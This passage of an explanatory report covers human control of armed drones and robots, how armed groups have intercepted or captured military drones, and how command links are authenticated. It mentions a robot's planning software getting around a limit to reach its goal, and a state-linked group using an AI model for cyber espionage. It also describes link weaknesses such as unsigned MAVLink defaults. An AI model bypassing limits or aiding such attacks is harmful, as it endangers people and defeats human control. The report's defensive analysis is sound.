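# Keeping Lethal Robots Under Human Control: Safeguards Against Bypass, Hacking and Capture by Armed Groups

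## Who controls a lethal robot, and how that control can be lost

A lethal robot is an uncrewed armed machine that works in the air, on land or at sea. People steer some continuously by remote control, while others carry out part or all of a mission by themselves. Armed drones are the most familiar kind. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

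A lethal robot acts on any order that reaches it in a form its electronics accept. Unless its designers built in a way to check who sent an order, that includes orders from someone convincingly imitating a lawful commander. The people responsible for the robot therefore need ultimate human control, the standing power to set its limits, change its orders and stop it. They can lose that power through circumvention, when the robot's software, its operators, an insider or a supplier bypasses it from within. They can also lose it through takeover, when an outsider makes the robot carry out the outsider's orders. The outsiders of most concern are armed groups, meaning organised non-state groups that use violence, such as insurgents and terrorist organisations.

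### One order, from commander to gun

An invented example, the patrol robot, helps show who controls a lethal robot. It is a tracked vehicle the size of a small car that patrols the inside of the fence around a military base. It carries a machine gun, a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a satellite-navigation receiver. A radio connects it to the guardhouse, where an operator watches its video. The guard commander decides when it may shoot, and a contractor supplies and updates its software.

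One night a truck breaks through the north fence, and the commander decides to stop it by force. She tells the operator, who sits at the control station, the set of screens, controls and software people use to direct the robot. He marks the truck on the video and presses the control to engage. The station's software turns that press into a digital message. The command link, here a radio channel, carries the message to the robot and carries the robot's video and status reports back. Other robots may use a satellite connection or a cable.

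On the robot, the onboard computer decodes the message, runs whatever checks its designers gave it, and works out what each part of the machine must do. It relies on the navigation system, which combines satellite signals with measurements of the robot's own movement to estimate where the robot is and which way it points. The computer needs that estimate to aim the gun and to apply any rule about where the robot may fire. To fire, the computer closes a switch in the firing circuit, the electrical path between the computer and the gun, and the resulting current fires the gun.

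The electric current that fires a robot's gun is physically the same whether it results from a commander's order, a forged message or a software bug, so nothing in the current shows whether the order was legitimate. Either a component earlier in the chain has to check where the order came from, or the firing circuit needs its own check.

Real chains have more people in them. CSIS describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone as the work of three to six people: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Above them, battle-management software such as Ukraine's Delta merges intelligence from many sources and tracks whose drone is where. CSIS expects such software to select targets before long without a human operator in the loop. A fault or an intruder in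 that software would corrupt the order at its source, and the later links would pass on the wrong order even if they all worked correctly.

A weapon can automate some of its functions and leave the rest to people. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide these functions into four: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates, but a person picks its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun automates only targeting, which it does with motion detectors.

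### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

US policy sorts weapons by who selects the target. The definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, and are now used well beyond the US military. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected, though it may find and track candidates, rank them and time the shot. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank.

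The patrol robot could run in any of these three ways on the same hardware. In semi-autonomous use, its software outlines the truck on the operator's screen, and the gun does not fire until he selects the truck as a target. Under supervision, the software selects the truck itself, and the gun fires after a countdown unless the operator objects. Without supervision, the software and gun do the same, but the guardhouse is empty, so nobody is there to object. The directive exempts supervised base-defense weapons from senior review only if they target equipment, so a patrol robot that selected people by itself would need that review.

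Some current weapons are capable of autonomous operation but are kept semi-autonomous by their design and operating procedures. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article by Noah Tan, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly execute a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with the operator in a supervising role. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. The Department's wording allows such a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, because it requires only that the system be "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected. Intention is a weak barrier, because where the limit is only a procedure or a software setting, anyone who can change it can change the weapon's category.

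The definitions are also hard to apply. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. An operator selected the formation, but nobody has looked at the individual tanks since, and the directive leaves open whether the drones may hunt them one by one. Analysts also disagree about which existing weapons count as autonomous. Tan thinks Israel's Harpy, which has attacked radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system, and he cites reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS says the V2U is the closest anyone has come to full end-to-end autonomy, but that no one has yet fielded a drone that achieves it.

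A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published a replacement by early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use. CSIS wants the new version to cover command software as well as the machines that carry the weapons, while Tan would keep the current categories and define them more precisely.

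### Why a human in the loop is not ultimate human control

Much of the public debate describes control by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates a human "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "out of the loop" with full autonomy.

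These phrases describe whether a person takes part in an engagement, but not who that person is or whether anyone with authority can stop the machine. If an insurgent gets hold of a working control station and picks each of the patrol robot's targets, there is a human in the loop for every shot even though the base has lost ultimate human control.

An authorised person in the loop may not add much either. The United States' *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Such an operator exercises little judgment, if any. The US government concluded that judgment over the use of force differs from control over the weapon, and its policy calls for judgment.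 The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

A good argument for this position is that defences such as the Aegis and Patriot systems hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so requiring a person to fire every shot would make them worse at protecting people. A commander who confines an autonomous weapon to one stretch of sea for one hour, and can shut it down during that hour, still has ultimate human control over it without firing each shot.

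The power to shut it down has to be usable, though. If the patrol robot gave its operator two seconds to object, he would have hardly any power despite his formal role. Firlej and Taeihagh compare two weapons that each choose their own final target. Nobody can override weapon A once it has started. A human can override weapon B but has very little time to do so, so it is unclear whether weapon B is under human control. They distinguish "control-by-design", which engineers settle before any engagement, from "finger on the button" control during one, and they find that the 2012 version of US policy gave no specific guidance on when or how an operator should use the button. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) told the UN talks that a supervisor needs enough time to intervene and a way to do it, either a communication link or physical controls. It added that even then such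 supervision is "not a panacea". Operators suffer from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. They may also have a poor picture of the situation, or feel less morally responsible because the machine stands between them and the act.

### Five ways of losing control

The Department of Defense's glossary classes jamming, spoofing, cyber-attack, sabotage of the supply chain and human error all as "failure". This makes some sense for people who test weapons, because any of these can end with the robot shooting at an unintended target, but it is too coarse for choosing a defence. Slides on the safety of uncrewed systems from a 2018 conference of NDIA, the US defence industry's association, come closer to what a designer needs because they list loss of communications, loss of control over the machine, loss of control over its weapons, and enemy jamming or taking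 control as separate hazards. Five cases need to be separated when the concern is the authority of the people in charge.

The mildest breach is when an outsider picks up the patrol robot's video and learns its route and blind spots. People often call this "hacking" a drone, but the outsider hasn't changed any orders, and the commander keeps all her powers. The defence is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only holders of the key can read it.

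Jamming prevents the commander from redirecting or stopping the robot, but it doesn't let anyone else direct it. The jammer drowns the radio signal in noise, so orders and reports no longer get through. The robot then follows its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever its designers programmed it to do when contact fails. CSIS describes dependence on a continuous link as the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed machines, because without it most fall out of the sky or drift off course. Hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also cut the link.

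An attacker who can't give a robot commands can still influence what it does by deceiving its sensors. Spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, can shift the position that the navigation system computes. If the commander then orders the patrol robot to the north fence, the robot can receive her order intact and still drive somewhere else. A decoy can also cause the camera software to label an empty tent as a vehicle.

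In a takeover, an outsider gives the robot commands and the robot carries them out. Any method of doing this counts, including forging a radio message or stealing a control station.

A lethal robot's safeguards can be bypassed without any outsider. An operator might switch off a safety check because it slows him down. A contractor's software update might, without notice, widen the area in which the gun is allowed to fire. The robot's own planning software might find a way to reach its assigned goal that gets around a limit. In all these cases the messages on the command link may be genuine, so a defence that looks only for intruders will miss the bypass.

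### What a link can and cannot guarantee

Engineers describe the security of a link by three properties. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the messages. Authenticity means each message came from an authorised sender and nobody altered it on the way. Availability means messages get through when people need them. Eavesdropping breaches confidentiality, taking over a robot with forged messages breaches authenticity, and jamming breaches availability.

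The patrol robot's link could have any one of these protections without the other two. If it has only encryption, an eavesdropper can't understand the messages, but with some forms of encryption an outsider can still alter or repeat them, and noise can still jam the radio. If it has only message authentication, which attaches proof of origin to every order, forged orders won't work. But anyone nearby can read that the robot will be at the north fence at two in the morning, and anyone with a strong enough transmitter can drown the order out. If it has only a radio powerful enough to get through almost any interference, orders will nearly always arrive, but eavesdroppers can read them and an intruder with a compatible transmitter can send orders too.

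For an armed machine, that last link is the most dangerous, because a forged command can give an attacker control of the weapon. A leak only gives away information, and jamming only suspends the operator's control. But jamming is less dangerous than forgery only if the robot does something harmless when it loses contact. If the patrol robot were an autonomous weapon system that went on selecting targets after contact failed, jamming an order to cease fire could kill as surely as forging an order to open fire. Because autonomy lets a robot do its job with less reliance on its link, it also makes the link more important for stopping the robot.

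None of the three properties protects against a decoy in front of the camera or circumvention. Even a perfect link would accurately transmit an order from a bribed operator.

### Capture, and three hard cases

Capturing a robot means taking physical possession of it, while controlling it means having it carry out your orders. The NDIA slides list "loss of ownership" to the enemy separately from the enemy taking control. An intruder could take over the patrol robot without capturing it, by sending it commands that it carries out from its usual place inside the fence. Insurgents could also capture the robot and load it onto a truck but fail to control it, because it rejects every command it receives.

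Suppose an armed group jams the link to a robot guarding the north fence, and the robot returns home, as its owners programmed it to do. The fence is now unguarded at a time the group chose, but the group cannot send the robot anywhere else, so it has jammed the robot without taking it over. Ultimate human control lapses while the jamming lasts, and nobody acquires it. The group still has a small influence over the robot, because it can trigger a predictable behaviour at will. How much harm this can do depends on the lost-link behaviour the owners chose. If the group also spoofed the navigation signal, so that the robot went to a field two miles away instead of home, the robot would be misled as well as jammed.

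An operator may approve every target without examining it. The patrol robot is then officially semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, but it behaves much like an autonomous weapon system because the software is selecting the targets. Whether anyone has lost control depends on what the commander ordered. If she told the operator to examine each target, he is bypassing a limit she set, which is circumvention even if he is merely tired and means no harm. If she knows about the habit and accepts it, the authorised people are still in control but are using their authority badly. In both cases the robot is easier to misuse, because anyone who can fool its camera no longer has to get past a human check.

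Finally, suppose insurgents drag the patrol robot away, but it never works again because its computer has erased its keys and the firing circuit stays open. The base has lost every power over the robot, but the insurgents have gained none of those powers, so this is a capture without a takeover. They may still learn something from the electronics, and they could use the machine gun if it can be taken off its mount and fired by hand.

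## What armed groups have done to military drones, and what they could do

Armed groups have repeatedly watched the video that military drones send back to their owners. They have also picked up crashed drones and equipment that soldiers left behind. But there appears to be no confirmed public case of an armed group taking control of an armed military robot and using it. In nearly all the well-supported incidents, outsiders could see what the drone saw but could not change what it did.

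### Watching the video

If a drone broadcasts its video without encryption, anyone in range with a suitable receiver can watch it. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin calculated in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) that a drone flying at 1,500 metres over flat ground is in line of sight of every point within almost 140 kilometres. The watcher transmits nothing, so the owner gets no warning.

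The deadliest known case dates from September 1997, when Israeli naval commandos on a night raid near the Lebanese village of Ansariya entered an orchard where Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed group, had planted bombs. The ambush killed 11 commandos according to The Jerusalem Post, or 12 according to Ynetnews' *Nasrallah describes 1997 ambush*. In August 2010 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said his fighters had set up the ambush using video intercepted from Israeli drones, and he showed some of it. Years later, JNS reports, he added that they had watched the video live for two weeks.

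Nasrallah was a partisan witness. In the same speech he accused Israel of murdering a former Lebanese prime minister and offered intercepted drone images as evidence for that too. His account of the ambush is credible mainly because the Israeli military came close to accepting it. Until 2010 the military had assumed that the ambush was random. After the speech it set up a panel of experts to examine the footage, and later that year military sources told The Jerusalem Post that the panel was close to determining that Hezbollah had intercepted the video and used it to plan the ambush.

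Accounts conflict on how soon Israel encrypted its drone feeds. According to *Hezbollah Claims it Hacked Israeli Drone Video Feeds* (2010), Nasrallah claimed that Israel encrypted all of them after the ambush. The Jerusalem Post described encryption as still under way 13 years on, and a later case from Gaza suggests the newspaper was closer to the truth.

In July 2009, US forces in Iraq found recordings of drone video on a captured militant's laptop. The Wall Street Journal broke the story that December. AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reports that Shiite militants backed by Iran had captured live video with commercial software that cost $25.95. The drones included the Predator, which can carry Hellfire missiles, so an armed group had got into the communications of an armed robot, though only the video it sent out. A senior defence official quoted in HeraldNet's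 *Some insurgents intercept U.S. spy drone videos* (2009) saw no evidence that militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them. The video let the militants see buildings and roads the military might be about to attack.

Another official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of", but in 2012 Stars and Stripes, citing Wired, wrote that more than half of the Predators and Reapers (a larger armed drone) were still broadcasting without encryption. Bellovin had suspected that the problem would be hard to fix. Video encryption was uncommon and expensive when engineers designed the Predator in the mid-1990s, and by 2009 the military owned a large stock of ground stations built to receive unencrypted signals. He also pointed out that if the video were encrypted, soldiers in the field would need keys and the training to load and protect them.

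The US government had known of the flaw since the 1990s but assumed its adversaries could not exploit it. The Jerusalem Post attributes Israel's unencrypted drone to a similar miscalculation about Hezbollah. Both assumptions proved wrong against armed groups that had a state's help.

Israeli prosecutors say the Gaza case began in 2012. In March 2016 they charged Majd Ouida, a 22-year-old electronics engineer, with intercepting drone video for Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Israel charges Islamic Jihad hacker for spying on IDF drones* (2016) recounts the indictment's claim that he failed twice before succeeding, and showed his handlers some of the footage. While watching, he realised that the drone was following people who stored and launched missiles. According to the Jerusalem Post's report on the indictment, he could also pinpoint the position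 of every Israeli military drone. His access lasted until 2014, when somebody blocked it, but the report doesn't explain how.

These are a prosecution's allegations. If they are true, an armed group was still intercepting Israeli drone video 15 years after Ansariya. The indictment also alleges that Ouida tried and failed to break into two Israeli mobile phone companies, which would mean the military's drones were an easier target for him than a commercial phone network.

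The most recent claim is the weakest. In June 2026 Handala, a hacker group linked to Iran, said it had breached FBI drones and had seen "every image and every suspect" for months. The FBI was then flying drones around World Cup stadiums to guard against unauthorised aircraft. *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones*, an AFP report published by Space War, says that SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors jihadist organisations, traced one of the supposedly stolen videos to a software company's promotional footage from December 2024. The footage showed a US police department surveying tornado damage. El Imparcial's *Un grupo hacker proiraní afirmó haber tomado el control de los drones* (2026) reports that the FBI called the claims completely false.

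The breach is therefore unconfirmed, and no repair is known. SITE quoted Handala as describing access to images, whereas El Imparcial reported in its headline that the group had taken control of the drones. Handala may also not be an armed group in the ordinary sense, since the US Justice Department calls it a front for Iran's intelligence ministry (DroneXL, 2026).

### Interfering, capturing and commanding

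Interference goes a step further than watching. In December 2015 Timothy Bennett, a programme manager at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that traffickers on the Mexican border were jamming and spoofing the satellite navigation of surveillance drones. According to Defense One's *DHS* (2015), he complained that officers trying to map smuggling routes could not get good coordinates. The department could not say how often this happened.

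Those drones carried no weapons, and nobody reported that the traffickers could steer them. The case matters because the traffickers were not a state and, by Bennett's account, had simply spent money on the problem. The department was funding countermeasures, but the detection equipment then available was heavy. Bennett gave the example of a 25-pound drone, which would lose payload or flying time if it had to carry another five pounds. The more ambitious diversions in the public record are the work of states. Iran, for example, claimed to have diverted a US RQ-170 drone that it captured in 2011.

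Armed groups have physically obtained military drones. In 2015 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, announced that it had an Israeli Skylark drone in service. Hamas said the drone had crashed and a special unit had reassembled it, The Times of Israel reported. A video of the drone never showed it flying, according to Middle East Eye, and the Israeli military said it was not aware that Hamas had taken control of any drones. In Pakistan, one militant group claimed to have captured at least 10 of the security forces' drones, GNET reports. When Malian and Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kidal in April 2026, they abandoned ground-control equipment for Turkish-made Baykar drones, according to Janes (2026). A control station could be more valuable to rebels than a drone, depending on what is needed to make it work.

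Claims to have taken control of a drone are rarer, and nobody has confirmed them. In January 2016 a hacker collective called AnonSec said it had taken control of a Global Hawk, a large unarmed aircraft that NASA uses for research, and tried to crash it into the Pacific. The group published some 250 gigabytes of data, but Nextgov's *Hacking group claims to have cracked NASA drone* (2016) reports that NASA denied losing control of the aircraft. In April 2025 the armed wing of Islamic Jihad said it had "seized" two Israeli quadcopters on reconnaissance over central Gaza. The headline of Dawn's *Quds Brigades claims to take control of Israeli quadcopters in Gaza* (2025) describes this as taking control, but the group's short statement is equally consistent with bringing the drones down with a net or a lucky shot.

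### What secrecy could hide

The absence of confirmed cases is limited evidence that none occurred, because some may have gone unreported. Governments have reasons not to disclose that an enemy steered one of their weapons. The official who confirmed the Predator interceptions insisted on anonymity and would not discuss the repair. Armed groups may also keep quiet, because revealing a flaw could prompt the owner to fix it. Hezbollah said nothing in public about its drone intercepts for 13 years.

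A takeover that ended in an attack would be much harder to hide than an interception. It would leave wreckage, casualties and witnesses, and give the group a propaganda victory like the one Hamas tried to claim from a single crashed Skylark. So it is fairly unlikely that an armed group has seized a large armed drone, attacked something with it and left no public trace. A failed attempt, or a few seconds of control before a crash, that the owner recorded as a malfunction is more plausible. With small drones, even a successful takeover could pass unnoticed, since armies lose too many to investigate each loss.

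### Why hijack when you can build?

Secrecy may not be the main reason for the empty record, because armed groups have an easier way to get armed drones. The argument runs:

1. Commercial drones are cheap and easy to buy.
2. Armed groups already know how to turn them into weapons.
3. Taking over a military robot requires skills that few armed groups have.
4. So a group that wants an armed drone will build one instead of hijacking one.

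The first premise is true and, if anything, understated. A small quadcopter costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and insurgents have not always found even that worth paying. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) explains that militants in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region were slow to adopt drones partly because roadside bombs and suicide bombers were already cheap, accessible and very lethal. An armed group considering hijacking a military robot would therefore have to compare it with those weapons as well as with hobby drones.

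Armed groups' use of drones as weapons is now well documented. Islamic State dropped small munitions from commercial quadcopters in Iraq and Syria in 2016 and 2017, and other groups followed. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, studied the practice in Africa in *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (2024). A Reuters report of November 2026, published by Daily Sabah as *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026), describes insurgents there borrowing methods from the war in Ukraine. In Pakistan, terrorist groups have armed off-the-shelf drones and used them in at least 13 of the 40 districts of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, according to RSIS's *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones’ Diffusion into Pakistan’s Threat Landscape*. They mostly attacked police stations, convoys, checkpoints and the homes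 of militia members who oppose the Taliban. The drones also fly over the road checkpoints that used to keep these groups out of the main cities, so homemade drones give them a new way to reach those cities without any hacking.

The third premise is weaker, because a group that lacks a skill can get help from someone who has it. Skill is certainly scarce in some groups. CAPSS lists a lack of technical know-how among the reasons that militants in its region were slow to use even shop-bought drones. But Iran supplied the advanced intelligence equipment that surprised Israeli forces in Hezbollah's command centres in 2006, and Bellovin noted that people also blamed Iran for developing the interception technology that turned up in Iraq. Once somebody has packaged a technique as software, its users need little understanding of how it works. The skill of a group's own members is therefore a poor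 measure of what the group can do. Still, these cases do not show that a group could command a Predator, because takeover is much harder than interception.

The argument still clearly holds for small drones. A group that wants to drop a grenade on a checkpoint has no reason to attack a military command link. Handala inadvertently illustrated this when it threatened the World Cup. After boasting about the FBI's drones, it warned that small piloted drones "are everywhere" and that one might end up in a team's bus, an attack that would not require an FBI drone.

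### Reasons to hijack anyway

A homemade drone is not an adequate substitute for the most capable drones a group could steal, contrary to what the argument assumes. A Reaper carries precision-guided bombs and missiles and can stay in the air for many hours, and no workshop can improvise one from hobby parts. A sponsor state can supply something larger than a quadcopter, but sponsors attach conditions and may refuse to provide the most dangerous weapons.

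A large drone is also hard to keep flying, because it needs fuel, a runway, maintenance and trained crew. An audit cited by Defense One found that the unarmed Reapers of US border agencies cost $12,225 for each hour of flight. An armed group that took over a large drone in the air would probably have it for a single flight at most, until the owner shot it down. Realistically, the group could carry out one strike with the weapons already on board, which could still kill many people if the target were a crowded building.

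Hijacking costs less per robot when every robot of a given type has the same flaw, because most of the cost of finding the flaw comes once, whereas each additional drone costs roughly the same to build. If F is that one-off cost, c is the cost of each seizure once the flaw is found, b is the price of an adequate substitute, and n is the number of robots the group can seize before the owner fixes the flaw, then hijacking is cheaper when F/n + c is less than b. Suppose, to take invented figures, that F is $1 million and c is negligible. If the substitute is a $1,000 quadcopter, the group must seize more than a thousand robots for hijacking to be cheaper. If the substitute costs $500,000, it needs to seize only three. If no one will sell the group a substitute at any price, a single success might justify the expense.

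Fleet-wide flaws do occur. James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, reviewed the Iraqi interceptions and concluded that the drone fleet had a security flaw, which took years to fix. An eavesdropper can exploit such a flaw unnoticed for years, but the first robot to fire on its own side would prompt an investigation and perhaps a grounding order. The number n is therefore likely to be small unless the group seizes many robots at once. The worrying case for an owner is a fleet in which every robot accepts the same forged order and no one can ground them quickly.

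The remaining reason to hijack a military drone is to get the state that owns it blamed for an attack. If a drone with a state's markings and munitions hits a neighbouring country, the strike looks like an act of that state, whereas a homemade drone would suggest an armed group. An armed group that wanted two governments to fight each other might therefore get more from a few minutes of control over one military drone than from a hundred quadcopters. States already have this problem with one another. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Lithuania's account of Russia steering Ukrainian drones onto the territory of Ukraine's allies.

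No armed group is known to have done this, and a group could attempt something similar far more easily by lying. It could claim to have caused a real accident with a military drone, or a government could blame hackers for a strike it had ordered. SITE was able to show that Handala's evidence was false because it could find the original video. In a border crisis, the drone's owner would need trustworthy records within hours, showing which orders the drone received and who sent them.

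### Does AI lower the skill needed?

The assumption that skill is scarce is the one most likely to stop being true. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) forecast that AI would make attacks cheaper and so let more people carry them out. This is already happening in ordinary computer hacking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, describes an early case. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, and the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes listed stolen credentials that did not work.

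A year later this kind of help had spread well beyond states. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. An armed group could obtain either. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

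Neither report concerns weapons, and attacking a drone's command link is very different from attacking an office network. AI can help someone analyse software and write code, but it doesn't supply a military radio, a position within range, or a Reaper to practise on. If a robot accepts only orders authenticated with a secret key, help with programming will not reveal the key, although it might uncover a mistake in the software that checks for it. The British centre was describing something closer to attacks on the control stations, maintenance laptops and contractors' networks behind the robot, where an intruder could corrupt an order at its source.

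Persistence may matter more than skill in hijacking drones. If the indictment is accurate, Ouida failed twice before succeeding. An AI tool that makes the tenth attempt as easy as the first favours patient attackers of ordinary skill, at least where they can keep trying unnoticed. It also helps groups that prefer to build their own drones. If a lack of know-how was one of the things holding back militant drone programmes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, advice from an AI model could remove that obstacle before it helped anyone break into a protected military link. Easier hacking therefore does not necessarily make hijacking a better choice than building.

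AI makes it more dangerous to leave a known flaw in place. Owners can also use AI to search their own robots for flaws, with the advantage of having the machines and the source code. But AI speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them, which may require replacing hardware across hundreds of aircraft and ground stations. The Predator's video remained unencrypted for more than a decade after officials learned of the flaw, partly because they believed no adversary could exploit it. Owners who assume the same about a flaw in the command link now have less reason to expect that the necessary skill will stay rare until the repair is finished.

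## Protecting the command link

A robot that checks the source of each order can reject forged ones, however skilled the forger is with radios or software. This makes the command link one of the cheapest places to stop a takeover. The check does not protect against jamming, though, and getting a lawful order through jamming requires different equipment that usually costs more.

### Why encryption alone does not stop false orders

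Encryption would have kept the militants in Iraq from watching the Predator's video, but it does not by itself stop an outsider from altering an order.

Many ciphers use the key to generate a long secret stream of ones and zeros that determines which bits of the message to flip. The receiver generates the same stream and flips the same bits back. The sender transmits C = P ⊕ K, where P is the message, K is the secret stream, and ⊕ means flipping each bit of the first wherever the second has a one. If an attacker flips a further set of bits, D, on the way, the receiver computes C ⊕ D ⊕ K, which equals P ⊕ D. The decrypted message then contains exactly the attacker's changes, and the attacker doesn't need to know K to make them. If a single bit in the patrol robot's orders separated "hold fire" from "fire", an attacker could flip that bit even though this kind of encryption would prevent them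 from reading it.

Other ciphers scramble the message in blocks, so a change in transit produces gibberish. That is safer, but the robot still needs a way to recognize the gibberish and reject it. If 16 of the 256 possible values of an order code are valid, a random value will be a valid order one time in 16. An outsider could also record a genuine encrypted order and send it again a week later, and it would still decode correctly.

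*MAVSec* (2019) reviewed earlier proposals for protecting MAVLink, the message format that the main open-source drone autopilots use. One proposal encrypted the messages with a sound cipher but did not authenticate them, so an attacker could forge messages. Two others used the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and gives almost no protection.

Encryption also protects a command only on the part of the route it covers. In the experiments in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026), a drone on a 5G network carried out an altered command even though the radio link was encrypted and the control station showed a normal session. The check on commands therefore has to cover the whole route from the control station to the robot.

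The Parrot AR.Drone, a toy quadcopter flown from a phone, had neither encryption nor authentication. In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar released SkyJack, a drone that found Parrots within Wi-Fi range and took them over, so that its pilot could steer them and see through their cameras. The Parrot accepted only one pilot at a time, but it could not verify who that pilot was. Authentication would have kept SkyJack from steering the drones, and encryption would have hidden their camera feeds.

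### How a robot checks an order

Suppose the patrol robot's commander wants it to stop. An authenticated order works like this:

1. Before the mission, the base loads the same secret key, a long random number, into the control station and the robot.
2. When the operator presses "stop", the station writes a message containing the order and the robot's identity.
3. The station adds a counter or timestamp that is higher than any it has used before.
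4. It feeds the key, the message and the counter into a mathematical function that produces a short number called a tag. Changing any bit of the input changes the tag unpredictably.
5. It transmits the message, the counter and the tag, but never the key.
6. The robot computes the tag for itself, using its own copy of the key, and compares the result with the tag it received.
7. If the tags differ, or the counter is no higher than the last one it accepted, the robot discards the message. Otherwise it stores the new counter and stops.

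The counter prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order and sends it again. If the commander ordered the robot to fire at the north fence on Monday, a copy sent on Tuesday would still carry a valid tag. The robot would reject it because the copy's counter is out of date, and an outsider who updated the counter would need a new tag.

Someone without the key can only guess the tag. A tag of t bits has 2<sup>t</sup> possible values, so each guess succeeds with probability 2<sup>-t</sup>, and one success takes 2<sup>t</sup> guesses on average. For a 48-bit tag, that is about 281 trillion guesses, or about 8,900 years at 1,000 guesses a second. At the same rate, guessing a 32-bit tag would take about 50 days on average, and a 16-bit tag about a minute.

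Guesses against different robots add up. An attacker who could send 1,000 guesses a second to each of 10,000 robots would expect one success in about 11 months, though it would deliver only one order to one robot and would not reveal the key. Slow radios make that rate harder to reach. The tags alone would need 48 kilobits a second to each robot, and *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) gives 19.2 to 250 kilobits a second as the usual range for MAVLink radios.

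### MAVLink signing and its default setting

Version 2 of MAVLink offers an optional form of this protection, called message signing. *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies a 32-byte shared key and a timestamp that counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015. The tag is 48 bits long, so the 8,900-year figure applies. The receiver must discard a signed message if the tag is wrong or if the timestamp is either older than the previous message's in the same stream or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock.

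Signing adds 13 bytes to each message. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) warned that signing "is not free", but the extra load is small. At ten messages a second, the signatures would use about 5 percent of the capacity of the slowest of those radios and less than half a percent of the fastest's.

The calculation assumes a random key, but MAVLink also lets an owner create the key from a typed phrase. If the phrase is short or obvious, an outsider can search for it on a computer instead of guessing tags over the radio, so the length of the tag makes little difference. Using a random key generator, which MAVLink allows, removes this weakness.

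The bigger problem is that owners have to turn signing on. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists signing as "Disabled (default)" in PX4, one of the two leading open-source autopilots. Even after an owner changes that setting, PX4 accepts every message until someone has also loaded a key. With both steps done, it still accepts a few unsigned messages, such as collision warnings and reports of nearby air traffic, because some of the equipment that sends them cannot sign. These messages are reports rather than orders, but accepting them unsigned is safe only if the robot does nothing drastic in response.

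Replay protection also has a gap. PX4 saves its latest timestamp when it shuts down properly, but most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so after a restart the saved timestamp is typically from the day somebody loaded the key. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute, which would nearly close the gap.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many operators leave signing off, but most probably keep the default setting. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes the typical MAVLink network as one that accepts any message it receives as genuine. In March 2026 a public vulnerability notice listed this lack of required authentication as a critical flaw. *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the version published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) recorded no known exploitation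 when the notice came out. The remedy was to turn on message signing, which PX4 already supported.

This affects armed robots because militaries also use open-source autopilots. Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 reportedly relied on ArduPilot, the other leading one. Large military drones generally use separate, government-approved cryptographic equipment, so MAVLink's defaults don't show how well a Reaper authenticates commands.

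### Issuing, changing and cancelling keys

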